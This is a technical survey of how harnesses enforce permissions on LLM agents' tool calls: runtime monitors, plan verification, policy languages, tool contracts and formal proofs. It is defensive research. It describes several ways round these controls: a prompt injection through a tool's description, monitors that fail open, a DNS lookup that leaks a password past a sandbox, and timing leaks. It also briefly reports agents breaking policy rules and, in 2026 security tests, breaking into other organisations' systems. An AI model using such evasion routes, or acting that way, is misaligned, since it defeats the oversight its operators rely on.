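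Even accurate annotations leave most of the policy unspecified. They can mark send_email as non-idempotent, but they can't specify which address it may use. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2026 census of 98,291 registered tools, in which Trofimov and Novikov found that the annotations are common but too coarse to describe what a call does.

### Calls that cannot work

A permitted call can still fail if it rests on a false assumption about the world. If the folder in the summary task is really called /work/agreements, the policy allows read_folder("/work/contracts"), but that folder doesn't exist. *StateMirror* treats such assumptions as preconditions. It collects the conditions that a proposed call depends on, such as "this file exists" or "this module defines that name", and tests each one in the actual workspace. If any are false, the system warns the agent before the call runs.

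The study behind it examined 4,398 public runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent. About 8% of the calls (9,595 of 120,801) had a false precondition. The rate was 8.2% in failed runs and 6.2% in successful ones, so the overall rate was little affected by the sample having roughly four failed runs for each successful one. About 43% of the false preconditions concerned files, paths or the working directory, and another 42% concerned Python modules and the names they define.

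Recovering from one of these failed commands took an agent a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens. In 30% of the cases, the agent never tried the corrected command.

*StateMirror* then tested the detector on 2,508 labelled calls from failed runs of four coding agents. The detector found 72% of the calls with a false precondition, and 94% of its warnings were correct. Three language models judged the same calls from a description of the workspace, and the best of them found 53%, with 69% of its warnings correct. The detector took a median of 1.5 milliseconds per call, compared with 18 seconds for that model. In a live test on 79 tasks, the warnings reduced running time by 15.8% and token use by 11.8%, without reducing the number of tasks solved.

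ToolGate checks a precondition against its own record, which may be out of date, whereas StateMirror checks the files themselves. If StateMirror can't determine whether a condition holds, it lets the call run. This is reasonable when the worst outcome is an error message, but if the harness can't determine whether a permission clause holds, it should refuse the call.

### Policies that judge each call alone

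Some policy languages are designed for deciding whether to permit the current call. One is Progent (Shi et al., 2025), which Kovalenko and Redchych describe as giving each tool call only the privileges it needs. A Progent rule permits or forbids a tool depending on its arguments. In Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon, a policy permits or forbids a request based on who makes it, the action requested, the resource involved, and any other context the application supplies. Amazon's service for running agents, Bedrock AgentCore, can apply Cedar policies to tool calls.

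Rules of this kind can express the clause on arguments, that send_email may run only if r is Dana's address. But a rule that depends only on the call can't express the other three. Calls 5 and 6 in the example are identical, so the rule has to permit both or forbid both, while the count clause permits only call 5. The same problem arises for order, because write_file("/work/summary.md", T) is the same call before and after the agent reads the contracts, and for agreement, because whether emailing T is right depends on what the agent last wrote.

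The usual remedy is to supply the missing history. Before each decision, a harness could add three values to Cedar's context: whether the agent has read the contracts, how many emails it has sent, and which text it last wrote. All four clauses then become simple comparisons. Progent's rules can also change during a run, so an update after the first email could forbid more. In both cases, ordinary software outside the policy has to record the history correctly. FORGE, a 2026 system by Palumbo and colleagues, has the history built in. According to Ciliberto and colleagues, its rules can refer to the whole history of a run and to external facts.

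| Approach | Arguments | Order | Count | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that sees only the call | Yes | No | No | No |
| The same rule with the history supplied | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *ToolGate* | No | Yes | Only if it accepts the reply to the first email | No |
| Ciliberto and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a counter | Yes |
| Effect classes of Kovalenko and Redchych | No | Only "read what you change" | Only exact repeats | No |

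For the summary task, a rule that is given the history is probably the best choice, since it can express the whole policy without requiring the agent to prove anything. Ciliberto and colleagues object that whoever writes such rules must foresee every situation in which a permitted call could do harm. They compare this to driving, where it's easy to define a crash but much harder to list every situation in which accelerating, braking or steering could lead to one.

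The difference also appears when an agent gets new tools. Suppose someone adds a calendar tool to the summary agent, and the tool emails invitations whose text the agent chooses. A count clause that mentions only send_email doesn't cover these invitations, so the agent could email Dana the summary and then send it again as an invitation. A constraint on the total number of emails covers both tools unchanged, but only if whoever models the calendar tool knows that its invitations go out by email.

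## When is an agent's permission checked?

Suppose a support agent can open a ticket, ask the customer whether the problem is solved, pass the ticket to a specialist, and close it. Its employer sets two rules. The agent may close a ticket only after the customer has said yes, and every opened ticket must be closed.

A harness can have the model write out a whole plan and check it against these rules before any tool runs, check each call when the model proposes it, or do both. Checking the plan can reveal that a final step is missing, but the agent may later depart from the plan. Checking each call covers whatever the agent actually does, but the harness can consider only that call and the ones before it.

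### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and can only stop it. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, whose violations no later step can undo. The monitor decides from the steps so far, so if it stops one run at some point, it stops every run that begins the same way. A violation must therefore be final when the monitor stops the run, because otherwise the monitor would also stop runs that would have gone on to satisfy the policy.

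The rule about the customer's answer is a safety property, because the agent violates it as soon as it closes a ticket without a yes. The rule that every opened ticket must be closed is not a safety property, because an open ticket can always be closed later. If the monitor stops the agent after the trace ⟨open(7)⟩, ticket 7 stays open for good, although the agent might have closed it. If the monitor lets the agent continue, the agent may work on other things forever. Schneider's result also excludes noninterference, since a monitor checks each run by itself and noninterference depends on comparing runs.

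A harness can approximate the second rule in several ways:

- It can forbid opening a ticket while another is open. This is a safety property, and it leaves at most one ticket open.
- It can reject the agent's final message as long as a ticket is open. An agent that runs out of time or money still leaves the ticket open.
- It can close the ticket itself, which takes more power than Schneider's monitors have. If the customer hasn't said yes, this violates the other rule.

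Adding a deadline to a requirement doesn't make it enforceable by a monitor that can only stop the agent. "Close each ticket within an hour" is a safety property, but if the monitor stops the agent while a ticket is open, the deadline still passes. Such a monitor therefore can't enforce every safety property.

### A program instead of an action

In *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), Meijer proposes that the model write a program, called a workflow, instead of calling tools directly. The workflow lists the tool calls, names each result, and specifies which step comes next. The harness runs no part of it until a verifier has confirmed that it meets its accompanying proof obligations. Checking a proof is easy even though finding one may be hard, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the workflow.

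In one of Meijer's examples, a user asks for a summary of her emails. As in CaMeL, an instruction hidden in an email can't add a step to the finished workflow. But an attacker may reach the model earlier, through the email tool's description, and tell it to send every summary to an outside address. Meijer therefore adds a rule that no inbox data may flow into an email to an address outside the company. A program-analysis tool finds the forbidden path, and the harness rejects the workflow before fetching anything.

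Meijer contrasts this with monitoring, which he says detects violations after they occur. That is true of a monitor that reads logs. A monitor that checks calls before they run would also block the outgoing email, although the agent would already have read the inbox.

Other obligations concern what the workflow achieves. Say a folder contains foo.txt, bar.txt and notes.txt, and the user wants the first two deleted. The deletion tool accepts patterns, and the model writes a workflow with the single call `delete_file("*.txt")`. The obvious postcondition is

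foo.txt ∉ files ∧ bar.txt ∉ files

The workflow satisfies this postcondition, but it also deletes notes.txt. Meijer's remedy is a *frame condition*, which requires everything else to stay as it was. For the tool, he requires that delete_file not change any file that doesn't match the pattern. The workflow's postcondition needs a frame condition too, since otherwise the single call with the pattern still satisfies it. With both conditions, a verifier rejects that call and accepts two calls that delete the files by name. Separation logic would reject the call with the pattern even without a frame condition, because a precondition that covers only foo.txt and bar.txt doesn't permit access to notes.txt.

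Checking the support agent's plan in advance reveals a conflict between its rules. A plan that opens a ticket and then asks the customer has to cover both answers. If the answer is no, the first rule forbids closing the ticket and the second requires it, so the verifier rejects every such plan that finishes. The employer has to permit another outcome, such as passing the ticket to a specialist.

Meijer reports no experiments. He expects some checks to remain at run time, as Java's array bounds checks do. He also claims that verified workflows eliminate the need for rollbacks, which is too strong for tools that can time out or crash halfway through.

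### Checking a call while the model writes it

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, move the check into the moment when the model produces a call. Their system, Agent-C, has a small language for rules about the order of calls. The support agent's two rules would be roughly

Before(close(n), true, ask_customer(m), m = n ∧ output = "yes")

After(open(n), true, close(m), m = n)

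The second argument limits the calls to which the rule applies, and "true" means that it applies to all of them. Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic, in which variables can range over positions in the trace. The second rule becomes:

for every position t with a call open(n), there is a position t′ > t with the call close(n)

A rule can also query the tools' data. In a simulated shop, refunds had to go to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this rule in its prompt and still tried to send a refund to the PayPal account of a customer who had paid by credit card. Agent-C looks up the payment method before the call. With this check, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

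Agent-C adds each proposed call to the trace and passes the extended trace and all the rules to Z3, an SMT solver, which is a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. The call may run if some continuation of the trace satisfies all the rules. This is the same choice of Allowed that captures any safety property, applied to the rules jointly. Suppose a third rule forbids closing a ticket after passing it to a specialist. When the agent has opened ticket 7 and tries to pass it on, no single rule has been violated yet. But no continuation can satisfy both this rule and the one that requires closing the ticket, so Agent-C blocks the call. A monitor that checks each rule separately would allow it.

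The solver looks for one continuation that works, whereas a plan verifier checks the plan against every reply a tool may give. Agent-C therefore lets the agent open a ticket even though the customer may never say yes. If the model tries to finish while the ticket is open, Agent-C detects that the trace can't end there and ends the run with an error status. The ticket stays open, as expected from Schneider's result, but the harness at least has a record of the failure.

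How the solver steers the model depends on access to the model. With open-weight models, which developers can run themselves, Agent-C follows the call as it takes shape:

1. The model generates the name of a tool and then the arguments, one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C discards only that argument.
2. When the call is complete, Z3 checks it against the trace and the rules.
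3. If the call fails, Agent-C goes back to the tool name and samples again, with a penalty on the rejected choice.

Commercial providers don't reveal the probabilities that this requires, so Agent-C prompts their models again for a whole new call. After a fixed number of failures, it replaces the call with an error message, which the model receives on its next turn. Kamath and colleagues proved that every call Agent-C lets through keeps the trace compliant. A monitor that used the same solver could give the same guarantee, so checking during generation mainly saves work and leads the model to a permitted alternative.

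Agent-C was tested on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-bench. Another 34 tasks were added in which the user tries to get the agent to break the rules.

| Model | Conformance without Agent-C | With Agent-C | Tasks completed within the rules, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

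Open-weight models conformed in 38% of cases on average without protection, 74% when a second model judged their calls, 82% with the rule-based monitor AgentSpec, and 100% with Agent-C. The soundness theorem predicts perfect conformance, assuming that no other process changes the tools' data between the check and the call. The completion rates are therefore more informative, and they show that blocking calls didn't keep the agents from doing useful work.

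### Soteria's rules and plans

*Soteria* checks both the plan and the calls. Its rules are formulas about traces. One of its rules for an airline is that before the agent cancels a reservation, it must have verified that the customer hasn't flown any of the flights:

∀c : cancel. ∃c′ : no_flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

Before any call c that cancels a reservation, a call c′ to the tool no_flown must have returned "true" for the same reservation (c′ ≺ c means that c′ comes before c). Another symbol, ⇝, tracks where values come from, so a formula can require a refund amount to derive from a lookup of the reservation, which excludes amounts the model made up.

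A plan is a *guarded transition system*, a graph whose nodes are stages of the job. Each arrow between nodes has at most one tool call and may have a guard, which is a condition on the results so far. The plan may branch but not loop, and every path ends in success or a safe refusal.

Suppose a user wants to cancel the reservation RES123. Besides the rule about flown flights, the airline allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking. The model proposes this plan:

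| Stage | Call | Next stage |
|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | resv := get_reservation(RES123) | CHECK_AGE |
| CHECK_AGE | hrs := hours since the booking | CHECK_RULES |
| CHECK_RULES | none | DO_CANCEL if hrs ≤ 24, otherwise NOT_PERMITTED |
| DO_CANCEL | cancel(RES123) | DONE |

Soteria translates the plan for Dafny, a verifier that proves properties of programs automatically, and runs three checks:

- *Contracts.* What the plan has established before a call must imply the tool's precondition.
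- *Progress.* Execution must be able to reach every stage, and some guard must always be true. This holds at CHECK_RULES, since hrs is either at most 24 or more than 24.
- *Policy.* Every path must satisfy every formula. For this, Soteria adds ghost state: a step counter, a log of the calls to each tool, and a record of where each variable's value came from.

The third check catches the mistake. On the path to NOT_PERMITTED, the log of cancellations is empty, so the formula about flown flights holds trivially. On the path to DONE, the log contains one cancellation, but the log for no_flown is empty, so the required c′ doesn't exist. Dafny reports the failed formula, and Soteria prompts the model to repair the plan before any tool runs.

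The repaired plan has to call no_flown after LOOKUP. The formula also requires the result to be "true", so the plan has to branch on the result and refuse the cancellation if the customer has already flown.

Soteria also includes *sub-plans* for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. Each has its own contract and proof, so a larger plan can use it like a tool. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans passed verification within eight retries, compared with 38 of 60 without them. If no plan passes, Soteria uses the one with the fewest gaps and warns the model about the unproved rules.

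### After a blocked call

While the agent works, the model receives the plan as a flowchart, and each result removes the branches it rules out. If the booking turns out to be 26 hours old, only the refusal branch remains. The model can still propose any call, so a monitor adds each proposed call to the trace and evaluates the formulas.

If the model tries to cancel without first calling no_flown, the check for flown flights, the monitor blocks the call and returns the reason. The model then calls no_flown, gets "true" and tries again. The trace now contains the required entry, so the cancellation runs. If the flowchart offers no alternative to a blocked call, the model has to work one out itself.

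For high-stakes work, a strict mode accepts only fully verified plans and permits only the calls in the plan. If the user also asks about reservation RES456 and that lookup is not in the plan, the normal mode allows it because it breaks no rule, while the strict mode blocks it.

Some checks come too late to prevent an effect. If a rule depends on a call's result, the monitor can't finish evaluating it until the call has run. If a result violates the tool's postcondition, Soteria aborts the run, because its proofs relied on a false contract. In strict mode, a call that times out leaves the plan at the same stage, and the model retries. Retrying a payment could cause a double charge unless the tool uses idempotency keys.

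Soteria proves that every path of the plan fulfils obligations such as closing tickets, then checks them again on the finished trace in case the model departed from the plan. One benchmark rule of this kind requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A monitor that looks only at past actions cannot enforce this rule, although it can require a read before a write.

### How well Soteria worked

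The developers tested Soteria on 207 tasks from three benchmarks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a shop, and 43 that involve files, documents and the command line. They compared it with an unprotected agent, a second model that judges each call, and two rule-based monitors. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed without violating a rule, with the best of these four alternatives and with Soteria.

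| Model | Airline | Shop | Files and documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

Soteria's success rate was on average 1.7 times that of the best alternatives. It followed the rules in every task, while the alternatives did so in at most 93%.

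The experiment counts violations of the formulas, which may differ from the airline's or the shop's actual policy. A language model drafted the formulas, and the developers validated them by hand, which took a few hours per benchmark. They also corrected formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. The monitor enforces the same formulas used for scoring, so 100% conformance shows that the monitor works, but the score would still be 100% if a formula misstated the policy.

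Soteria's lead also depends on counting only violation-free runs. On the files benchmark, adding Soteria to an unprotected agent lowered the task completion rate from 30.2% to 18.6% with Opus and from 16.3% to 9.3% with Haiku. When the developers repeated the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals, but AgentSpec averaged 4.4 violations per run and Soteria had none.

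Another experiment added Soteria's parts one at a time and counted the violations in the airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 | 27 |
| With verification | 10 | 24 |
| With verification and sub-plans | 12 | 22 |
| With the monitor as well | 0 | 0 |

Verifying the plan prevented few violations on its own, because the model was free to depart from it. The plans seem to help more with completing tasks. In the shop, Opus without protection often gathered all the information and then transferred the customer to a person, and it made the change in only 57% of the tasks that required one. When a plan specified the change, Opus always made it.

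Soteria makes a new plan after each message from the user, which raised the cost of an airline task with Opus from $0.32 to $0.80. On the files benchmark, where one plan per task is enough, the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

### Verified code that calls unverified code

Agent-C and Soteria monitor a model's calls. A harness may also call an unverified plug-in, and a proof about the harness then depends on assumptions about the plug-in. SCIO*, a framework that Andrici and colleagues presented in 2024, checks such assumptions at run time. It is written in F*, a programming language whose function types can include preconditions and postconditions about past external actions.

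For example, the harness's proof might assume that the plug-in has closed every file it opened by the time it returns. SCIO* records the trace while the program runs and attaches a contract to the boundary between the harness and the plug-in. When the plug-in returns, the contract searches the trace for files that are still open. If it finds one, the harness gets an error instead of a result, so the harness's proof must also cover this case.

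A check made when the plug-in returns can't undo an email it has already sent. SCIO* therefore also requires the unverified code to perform all its external actions through a library that first checks each action against an access policy. The verified code doesn't need this check because its proof already covers its actions. Andrici and colleagues proved in F* that the combined program satisfies its overall trace property whatever the unverified part does.

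### Three levels of assurance

The grades of enforcement in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* follow from what it takes to break a rule, and the methods for enforcing an agent's permissions fall into the same order:

| Level | How the rule can fail | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in a prompt | The model makes a mistake or follows an injected instruction | "Close every ticket you open" in the instructions |
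| Checked in code | The check has a bug | Meijer's verifier, Agent-C, Soteria, the contracts of SCIO* |
| Capability absent | It can't fail | A tool that the harness never offers, a container that the agent's code can't open (TACIT) |

The study behind this ranking examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call a language model. Of the rules the programs imposed there, 70.5% were checked in code, 7.6% relied on the agent lacking the capability to break them, and the remaining 22% or so were only stated in a prompt. Code could have checked 268 of these prompt-only rules, which concerned the form of a reply, such as the maximum length of a list.

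They also used language models that did not see the code to work out which rules each of these places needs, and people reviewed the results. Where a rule called for removing a capability, the programs had removed it in only 25% of cases and used a check in code instead in another 40%.

Such checks can have simple bugs. In Skyvern, an agent that operates a web browser, the policy check denied a forbidden click in every test, but the code that performs clicks never read the decision. Gemini CLI, a coding agent, has an optional check in which a model decides whether a call complies with the security policy. If the request to the model fails, or the model's reply is empty or unreadable, the program allows the call.

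### Proving the harness

A proof about the harness can exclude bugs of this kind. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proposes proving, once and before deployment, that a harness enforces its policy whatever action the model proposes. The proof represents the model as a procedure without a body that may return any value of the type Action, which lists the kinds of action the harness accepts. Dafny has to consider every such value, so the proof doesn't depend on how the model was trained or what it is trying to do.

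Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, with four kinds of action. The policy has three parts:

- The agent may read only paths under a chosen folder.
- It may call only tools on a fixed list.
- It must stay within a maximum number of steps.

They first proved that an abstract model of the harness obeys this policy for every sequence of actions. They then proved that each step of a more detailed model of PocketFlow's main loop corresponds to a permitted step of the abstract one. A forbidden action produces an event with no effect. Dafny translates the verified code into Python, which runs the agent. To their knowledge, theirs is the first such proof for an agent framework.

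The result depends on several assumptions:

- Every external effect available to the agent passes through the verified loop. If a plug-in can open a network connection by itself, the theorem doesn't cover it.
- The events in the model match what happens outside. If the policy compares only the text of a path, a link inside the folder can still lead to a file elsewhere.
- The verifier, the compiler, and the small piece of code that turns the model's text into a value of the type Action work correctly.
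- The policy expresses what its authors intended.

Language models wrote the specifications and proofs for two example agents. To keep the models from just describing what the code does, Moon and Varshney had them state the safety property without seeing the code. In a comparison run, the models could see the code. One agent had data that matched no field in the policy template, and the models left the template's field empty. The rule about that field was then true of an empty list and restricted nothing. The proof still passed Dafny's verification and three further checks designed to catch worthless specifications.

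What the proof guarantees depends on the list of actions. A model can't send an email through a harness whose Action type has no email action, so this restriction has the highest level of assurance. But if the list includes running arbitrary shell commands, the proof covers only the decision to start the shell, not what the command does afterwards.

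## What can go wrong when every call meets its specification?

Suppose the agent that summarizes contracts for Dana runs on a harness with a machine-checked proof, and every call satisfies the policy. Things could still go wrong without any mistake in the proof. The mail tool might send a copy of each message to its developer, in which case the tool's formal contract is false. The policy might name dana@example.com when the user meant a different Dana. Or Dana might read a summary that omits a penalty clause and sign the contract.

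### When a tool's contract is false

A harness usually accepts a tool's contract without verifying it. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, give the example of a tool called write_file whose description says only that it writes text to a file. The tool does this, but it first sends its own name and the length of the text to a metrics service. If the user is working on secret software, sending this information may leak private data.

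The harness's trace omits this message because the harness records only its own call, write_file(p, s). Verifying the tool's code would reveal the problem, but verifying the harness would not, because that proof relies on the tool's contract being true.

Adam and colleagues, at Brown University, replace this assumption with a static analysis, which examines the tool's code without running it and considers every path that execution could take. It searches for library functions that write files or use the network, including those that the tool reaches only through other functions. The result is a *synopsis*, a short list of possible effects. The synopsis of write_file has three entries:

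- The path can influence a file write.
- The text can influence a file write.
- The text can influence a network write.

Before each call, software on the user's side compares the synopsis with the user's policy. If the policy forbids network writes while the agent handles sensitive code, the software blocks the call.

Nobody knows which path write_file will receive until the model makes the call, so the synopsis has to allow for every path on the machine. With the analysis alone, a policy that permits writes only in the user's workspace would block the tool completely. Tool developers therefore wrap each file or network operation in a small sandbox, which checks the actual path or address just before the operation runs. The user's side sends the sandbox's rules along with the call. A careless developer might leave out a sandbox or overwrite the rules, so a second analysis confirms that every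 effect passes through a sandbox and that the tool's code can't change the rules.

The team recorded three agent sessions, each with a harmless and a harmful version, and replayed them under four kinds of protection. In one session, the agent copies a configuration file into a project and publishes the project on GitHub. The file has only debugging settings in the harmless version but contains a secret key in the harmful one.

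| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around all tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with a sandbox for each operation | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The researchers chose these six cases themselves and supplied a suitable policy for each, so the test shows that the method can work but not how often it would fail in practice. The prototype analyses only tools written in Rust. Many tools are in Python or JavaScript, where a reliable analysis is harder and would reject more harmless tools. If a tool runs on another company's server, the user also needs evidence, for instance from special hardware, that the server runs the analysed code.

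Databases and web services lie outside the analysed code. The prototype can restrict a tool to certain web domains, but reading a post and publishing one may use the same domain.

### Contracts learned from past calls

*Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) uses language models to infer a tool's contract without reading its code. The contract covers what the tool requires, what it produces and how risky it is. The models infer it from the tool's name, description, argument schema and documentation, and sometimes from records of earlier calls.

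Babu and Iyer tested this on 100 invented tools whose correct contracts they knew. They scored each list of preconditions and effects with F1, a measure that reaches 1 only if the list contains every correct entry and no wrong ones.

| Evidence | Preconditions (F1) | Effects (F1) | Whole contract correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only, average of the models | 0.77 | 0.86 | 43% |
| Documentation, average of the models | 1.00 | 0.77 | 51% |
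| Documentation and call records, Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 77% |

Call records help because documentation often describes a result as a person would see it. For example, several models inferred that a calendar search produces a list of events. The next tool needed the identifier of one event, and a record of the state before and after the search showed that the search had supplied it.

The learned contracts worked well for choosing tools. In 102 simulated tasks, a filter used the contracts to show the agent only the tool it needed next. Agents succeeded in 98% of tasks with the best learned contracts, 99% with the correct ones and 77.5% when they could see all 100 tools.

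A missing effect matters more for permissions than it does here. A call record contains only effects that occurred during that call and that the recording software looked for. If write_file contacted the metrics service only for large files, the model would infer a false contract from records of small ones. Babu and Iyer used simulated calls, mostly successful ones, and warn that real records may miss rare behaviour. They also found that models working from documentation chose the correct risk label for only 67% of tools on average, and they recommend that people review the contracts of high-risk tools.

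Code analysis tends to err in the other direction, by listing effects that may never happen. This is the better error when setting permissions, because it leads to a refused call rather than a message sent unnoticed. Where the code is available, code analysis should therefore determine which tools are permitted, and learned contracts can help the agent choose among them.

### Why a shell has almost no useful contract

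Many coding agents have a tool run(c), which passes a command c to the operating system's shell. Its exact contract is that if {P} c {Q} is true, then {P} run(c) {Q} is true. This contract saves no work, because someone still has to specify every command separately and prove that it meets its specification.

A single contract for all commands is too permissive, because its postcondition has to allow everything that any command could do with the agent's account, from listing a folder to deleting it or sending it to a stranger.

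Inspecting the text of the command helps only in simple cases. The effects of `python report.py` depend on the contents of report.py, which the agent may have written a moment earlier. More generally, Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has a given behaviour. An analysis can still reject any command it cannot show to be safe, but for a shell that usually means refusing most useful commands.

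It is more practical to restrict the command's surroundings. The Brown prototype keeps a command's file changes in temporary storage and checks them against the policy when the command ends. Its network requests go through a proxy, a program in between that lets through only requests to permitted domains. If both parts work, every command c satisfies

{true} run(c) {no file outside /work has changed ∧ c has contacted only permitted domains}

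The proxy checks each request as it happens, so the second part also holds for a command that never ends. This contract is weak, since it lets the agent delete everything in /work, but it is true. If the agent needs the shell only to run a project's tests, the developer can replace it with a tool that does just that and write a much stronger contract.

### Translating a request into rules

If the tools' contracts are accurate, a harness can reliably enforce a policy, but the policy may not express what the user wants. Few users can write a policy in formal logic, so some systems have a language model derive it from the user's request.

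RefineAct, a system by Batole, Khomh and Rajan (2026), in *RefineAct*, translates a request into Prolog, a language for logical facts and rules. One of the paper's examples is "Transfer $500 to Alice if my balance exceeds $1000." The first translation contains the recipient, the amount, the threshold and a requirement to check the balance. A second step turns it into a plan:

| Step | Precondition | Postcondition |
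|---|---|---|
| check_balance | true | The balance is known |
| transfer_money to Alice, 500 | The balance is known | The transfer is complete |

RefineAct blocks the transfer until the agent has checked the balance, and then requires the user to confirm. But the plan omits the $1,000 threshold, so if the balance is $600, the transfer's precondition is true and RefineAct has no rule against the transfer. The Prolog had passed a software check that it was well formed.

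Batole and colleagues tested RefineAct on 144 tasks in ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools. The share of tasks with a safety failure fell from 77% to 39%, and the average helpfulness score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3. RefineAct flagged 27% of the proposed actions for revision, most often because the agent had skipped a step or tried to finish too early. In 68% of these cases, the agent found an acceptable action within three attempts.

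The experiment did not measure how often the Prolog rules matched the user's intent, which the paper lists as its main internal threat to validity. It is therefore unclear how many of the remaining failures came from wrong rules. Some may have occurred because RefineAct lets the agent's last proposed action proceed when the agent runs out of attempts, unless that action is to declare the task finished. A harness that enforces permissions would have to refuse that last action.

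RefineAct also generates patterns for dangerous inputs. It can reject any shell command that contains `rm -rf /`, which deletes everything on the machine, and ask for confirmation if a command contains `rm -rf`. Matching text is fragile because `rm -fr` does the same thing as `rm -rf` but doesn't match either pattern.

### How accurate are the translations?

In 2025, Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, did measure errors. Their system, VeriSafe Agent, checks agents that operate phone apps by tapping and typing. The app's developer first defines the facts that rules may mention, such as a restaurant's name or the time of a reservation. A language model then translates the request into rules. For "Reserve restaurant R before 7 PM", the main rule is

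RestaurantInfo(name = "R") ∧ ReserveInfo(date = Today, time < 19:00, available = True) → Reserve

The conditions on the left must hold before the agent reserves a table. To catch mistakes, a second model translates the rules back into English, and a third compares that translation with the request. When the agent is about to press a button, VeriSafe Agent works out how the press would change the app's state and checks the rules before the button's code runs.

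The test used 300 requests for 18 apps, and each request came with a recorded sequence of actions. In half the cases, Lee and colleagues had changed a detail of the request, for example from top-selling books to newly released ones, so that the actions no longer matched it. A correct checker should accept the matching sequences and reject the others.

| Version | All 300 requests | The 50 complex requests |
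|---|---|---|
| Without earlier translations | 94.3% correct | 88% correct |
| With suitable facts from earlier successful translations | 98.3% correct | 94% correct |

The better version rejected 2.7% of the matching sequences and accepted 0.7% of the wrong ones. Its feedback also helped agents finish their work. One agent completed 10 of 25 complex tasks by itself and 23 with the feedback.

The 0.7% covers only errors that contradict the words of the request, and users leave much unsaid. The rule for restaurant R accepts a table at 11 in the morning, although someone who asks for a table before 7 PM probably wants dinner. The rule also adds "today", which the request doesn't mention. If the developer has not defined a fact for the number of guests, no rule can restrict that number, and the agent may reserve a table for one. Lee and colleagues warn that facts that are too coarse leave loopholes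 like this, while facts that are too detailed cause false alarms.

Another weakness is that VeriSafe Agent blocks a rule-breaking action only if the agent has marked it as critical. Otherwise, it issues a warning, and the agent can proceed by repeating the action. A prompt injection could cause the agent to leave out the mark.

Given these error rates, translating a request shouldn't be able to give an agent new permissions. A safer design starts from a fixed policy that people have checked, as Soteria's developers checked their formulas, and lets the translation of each request only tighten it. If the translation omits the $1,000 threshold, a fixed limit on daily transfers still caps the damage. The user can also review examples instead of formulas. "This would allow a table at 11 a.m." is easier to judge than the rule about restaurant R, and a solver can search for such borderline cases.

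### Effects that the model leaves out

Even a true contract and a well-chosen policy cover only the effects that their writers thought of. Suppose that a sandbox lets a program connect only to example.com, and that the specification lists connections as the only network effect. The program has read the password "apple7" and tries to connect to apple7.example.org. The sandbox blocks the connection, but if the computer first looks up the address for that name, the query, which includes the password, can reach a name server that the attacker controls. The trace contains no connection, so the run satisfies the specification.

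How long a program takes can also reveal information. Suppose a program checks a password guess one character at a time and stops at the first wrong character. It rejects the guess "tiger" whether the password is "apple7" or "tiger2", but it takes slightly longer when the password is "tiger2" because more characters match. A trace that records only actions and results is the same for both passwords, so it shows no leak beyond the fact that the guess was wrong.

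The known remedy for both problems is to extend the model, though this only works for effects that someone has noticed. If name lookups count as external actions, the policy can restrict them. If the trace includes the time of each action, noninterference also requires the timing to be independent of the secret. Proving this is much harder, because the timing depends on the processor and whatever else the computer is doing.

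The model also has to include computers that the agent isn't supposed to reach. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their agents had broken into other organizations' systems during security tests.

Dana's actions after reading her email are harder to specify. A policy can require that she receive the text in summary.md, but whether she signs a bad contract depends on her judgement, her other information and her mood. No specification of send_email can guarantee anything about her decision without a model of Dana.

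### Can a proof cover what happens in the world?

Sceptics of formal verification for AI safety conclude that it cannot rule out the outcomes people worry about most. A proof applies to a symbolic description of the world, so it holds in the world only if that description is accurate enough. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal analysis to check a navigation computer's design for errors in every state it could reach. The analysis did not cover the dust, the parachute or a broken transistor.

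A harder case is an agent that orders DNA from a laboratory under a specification that the product must not harm anyone. A proof would need a model of what the DNA does in a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a body has trillions of more complicated ones. Even with perfect equations, the proof would need detailed measurements of the body's starting condition. The user would also have to know that the machine in the laboratory is the one the proof describes. AI systems may soon find proofs much faster, but the sceptics see little sign that these systems will supply such models and measurements.

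*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, addresses part of this problem. It proposes combining a *world model*, which describes how the AI system's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model. The world model can give probabilities instead of exact predictions, or a range where the right probability is unknown. The proof then establishes a limit on the risk.

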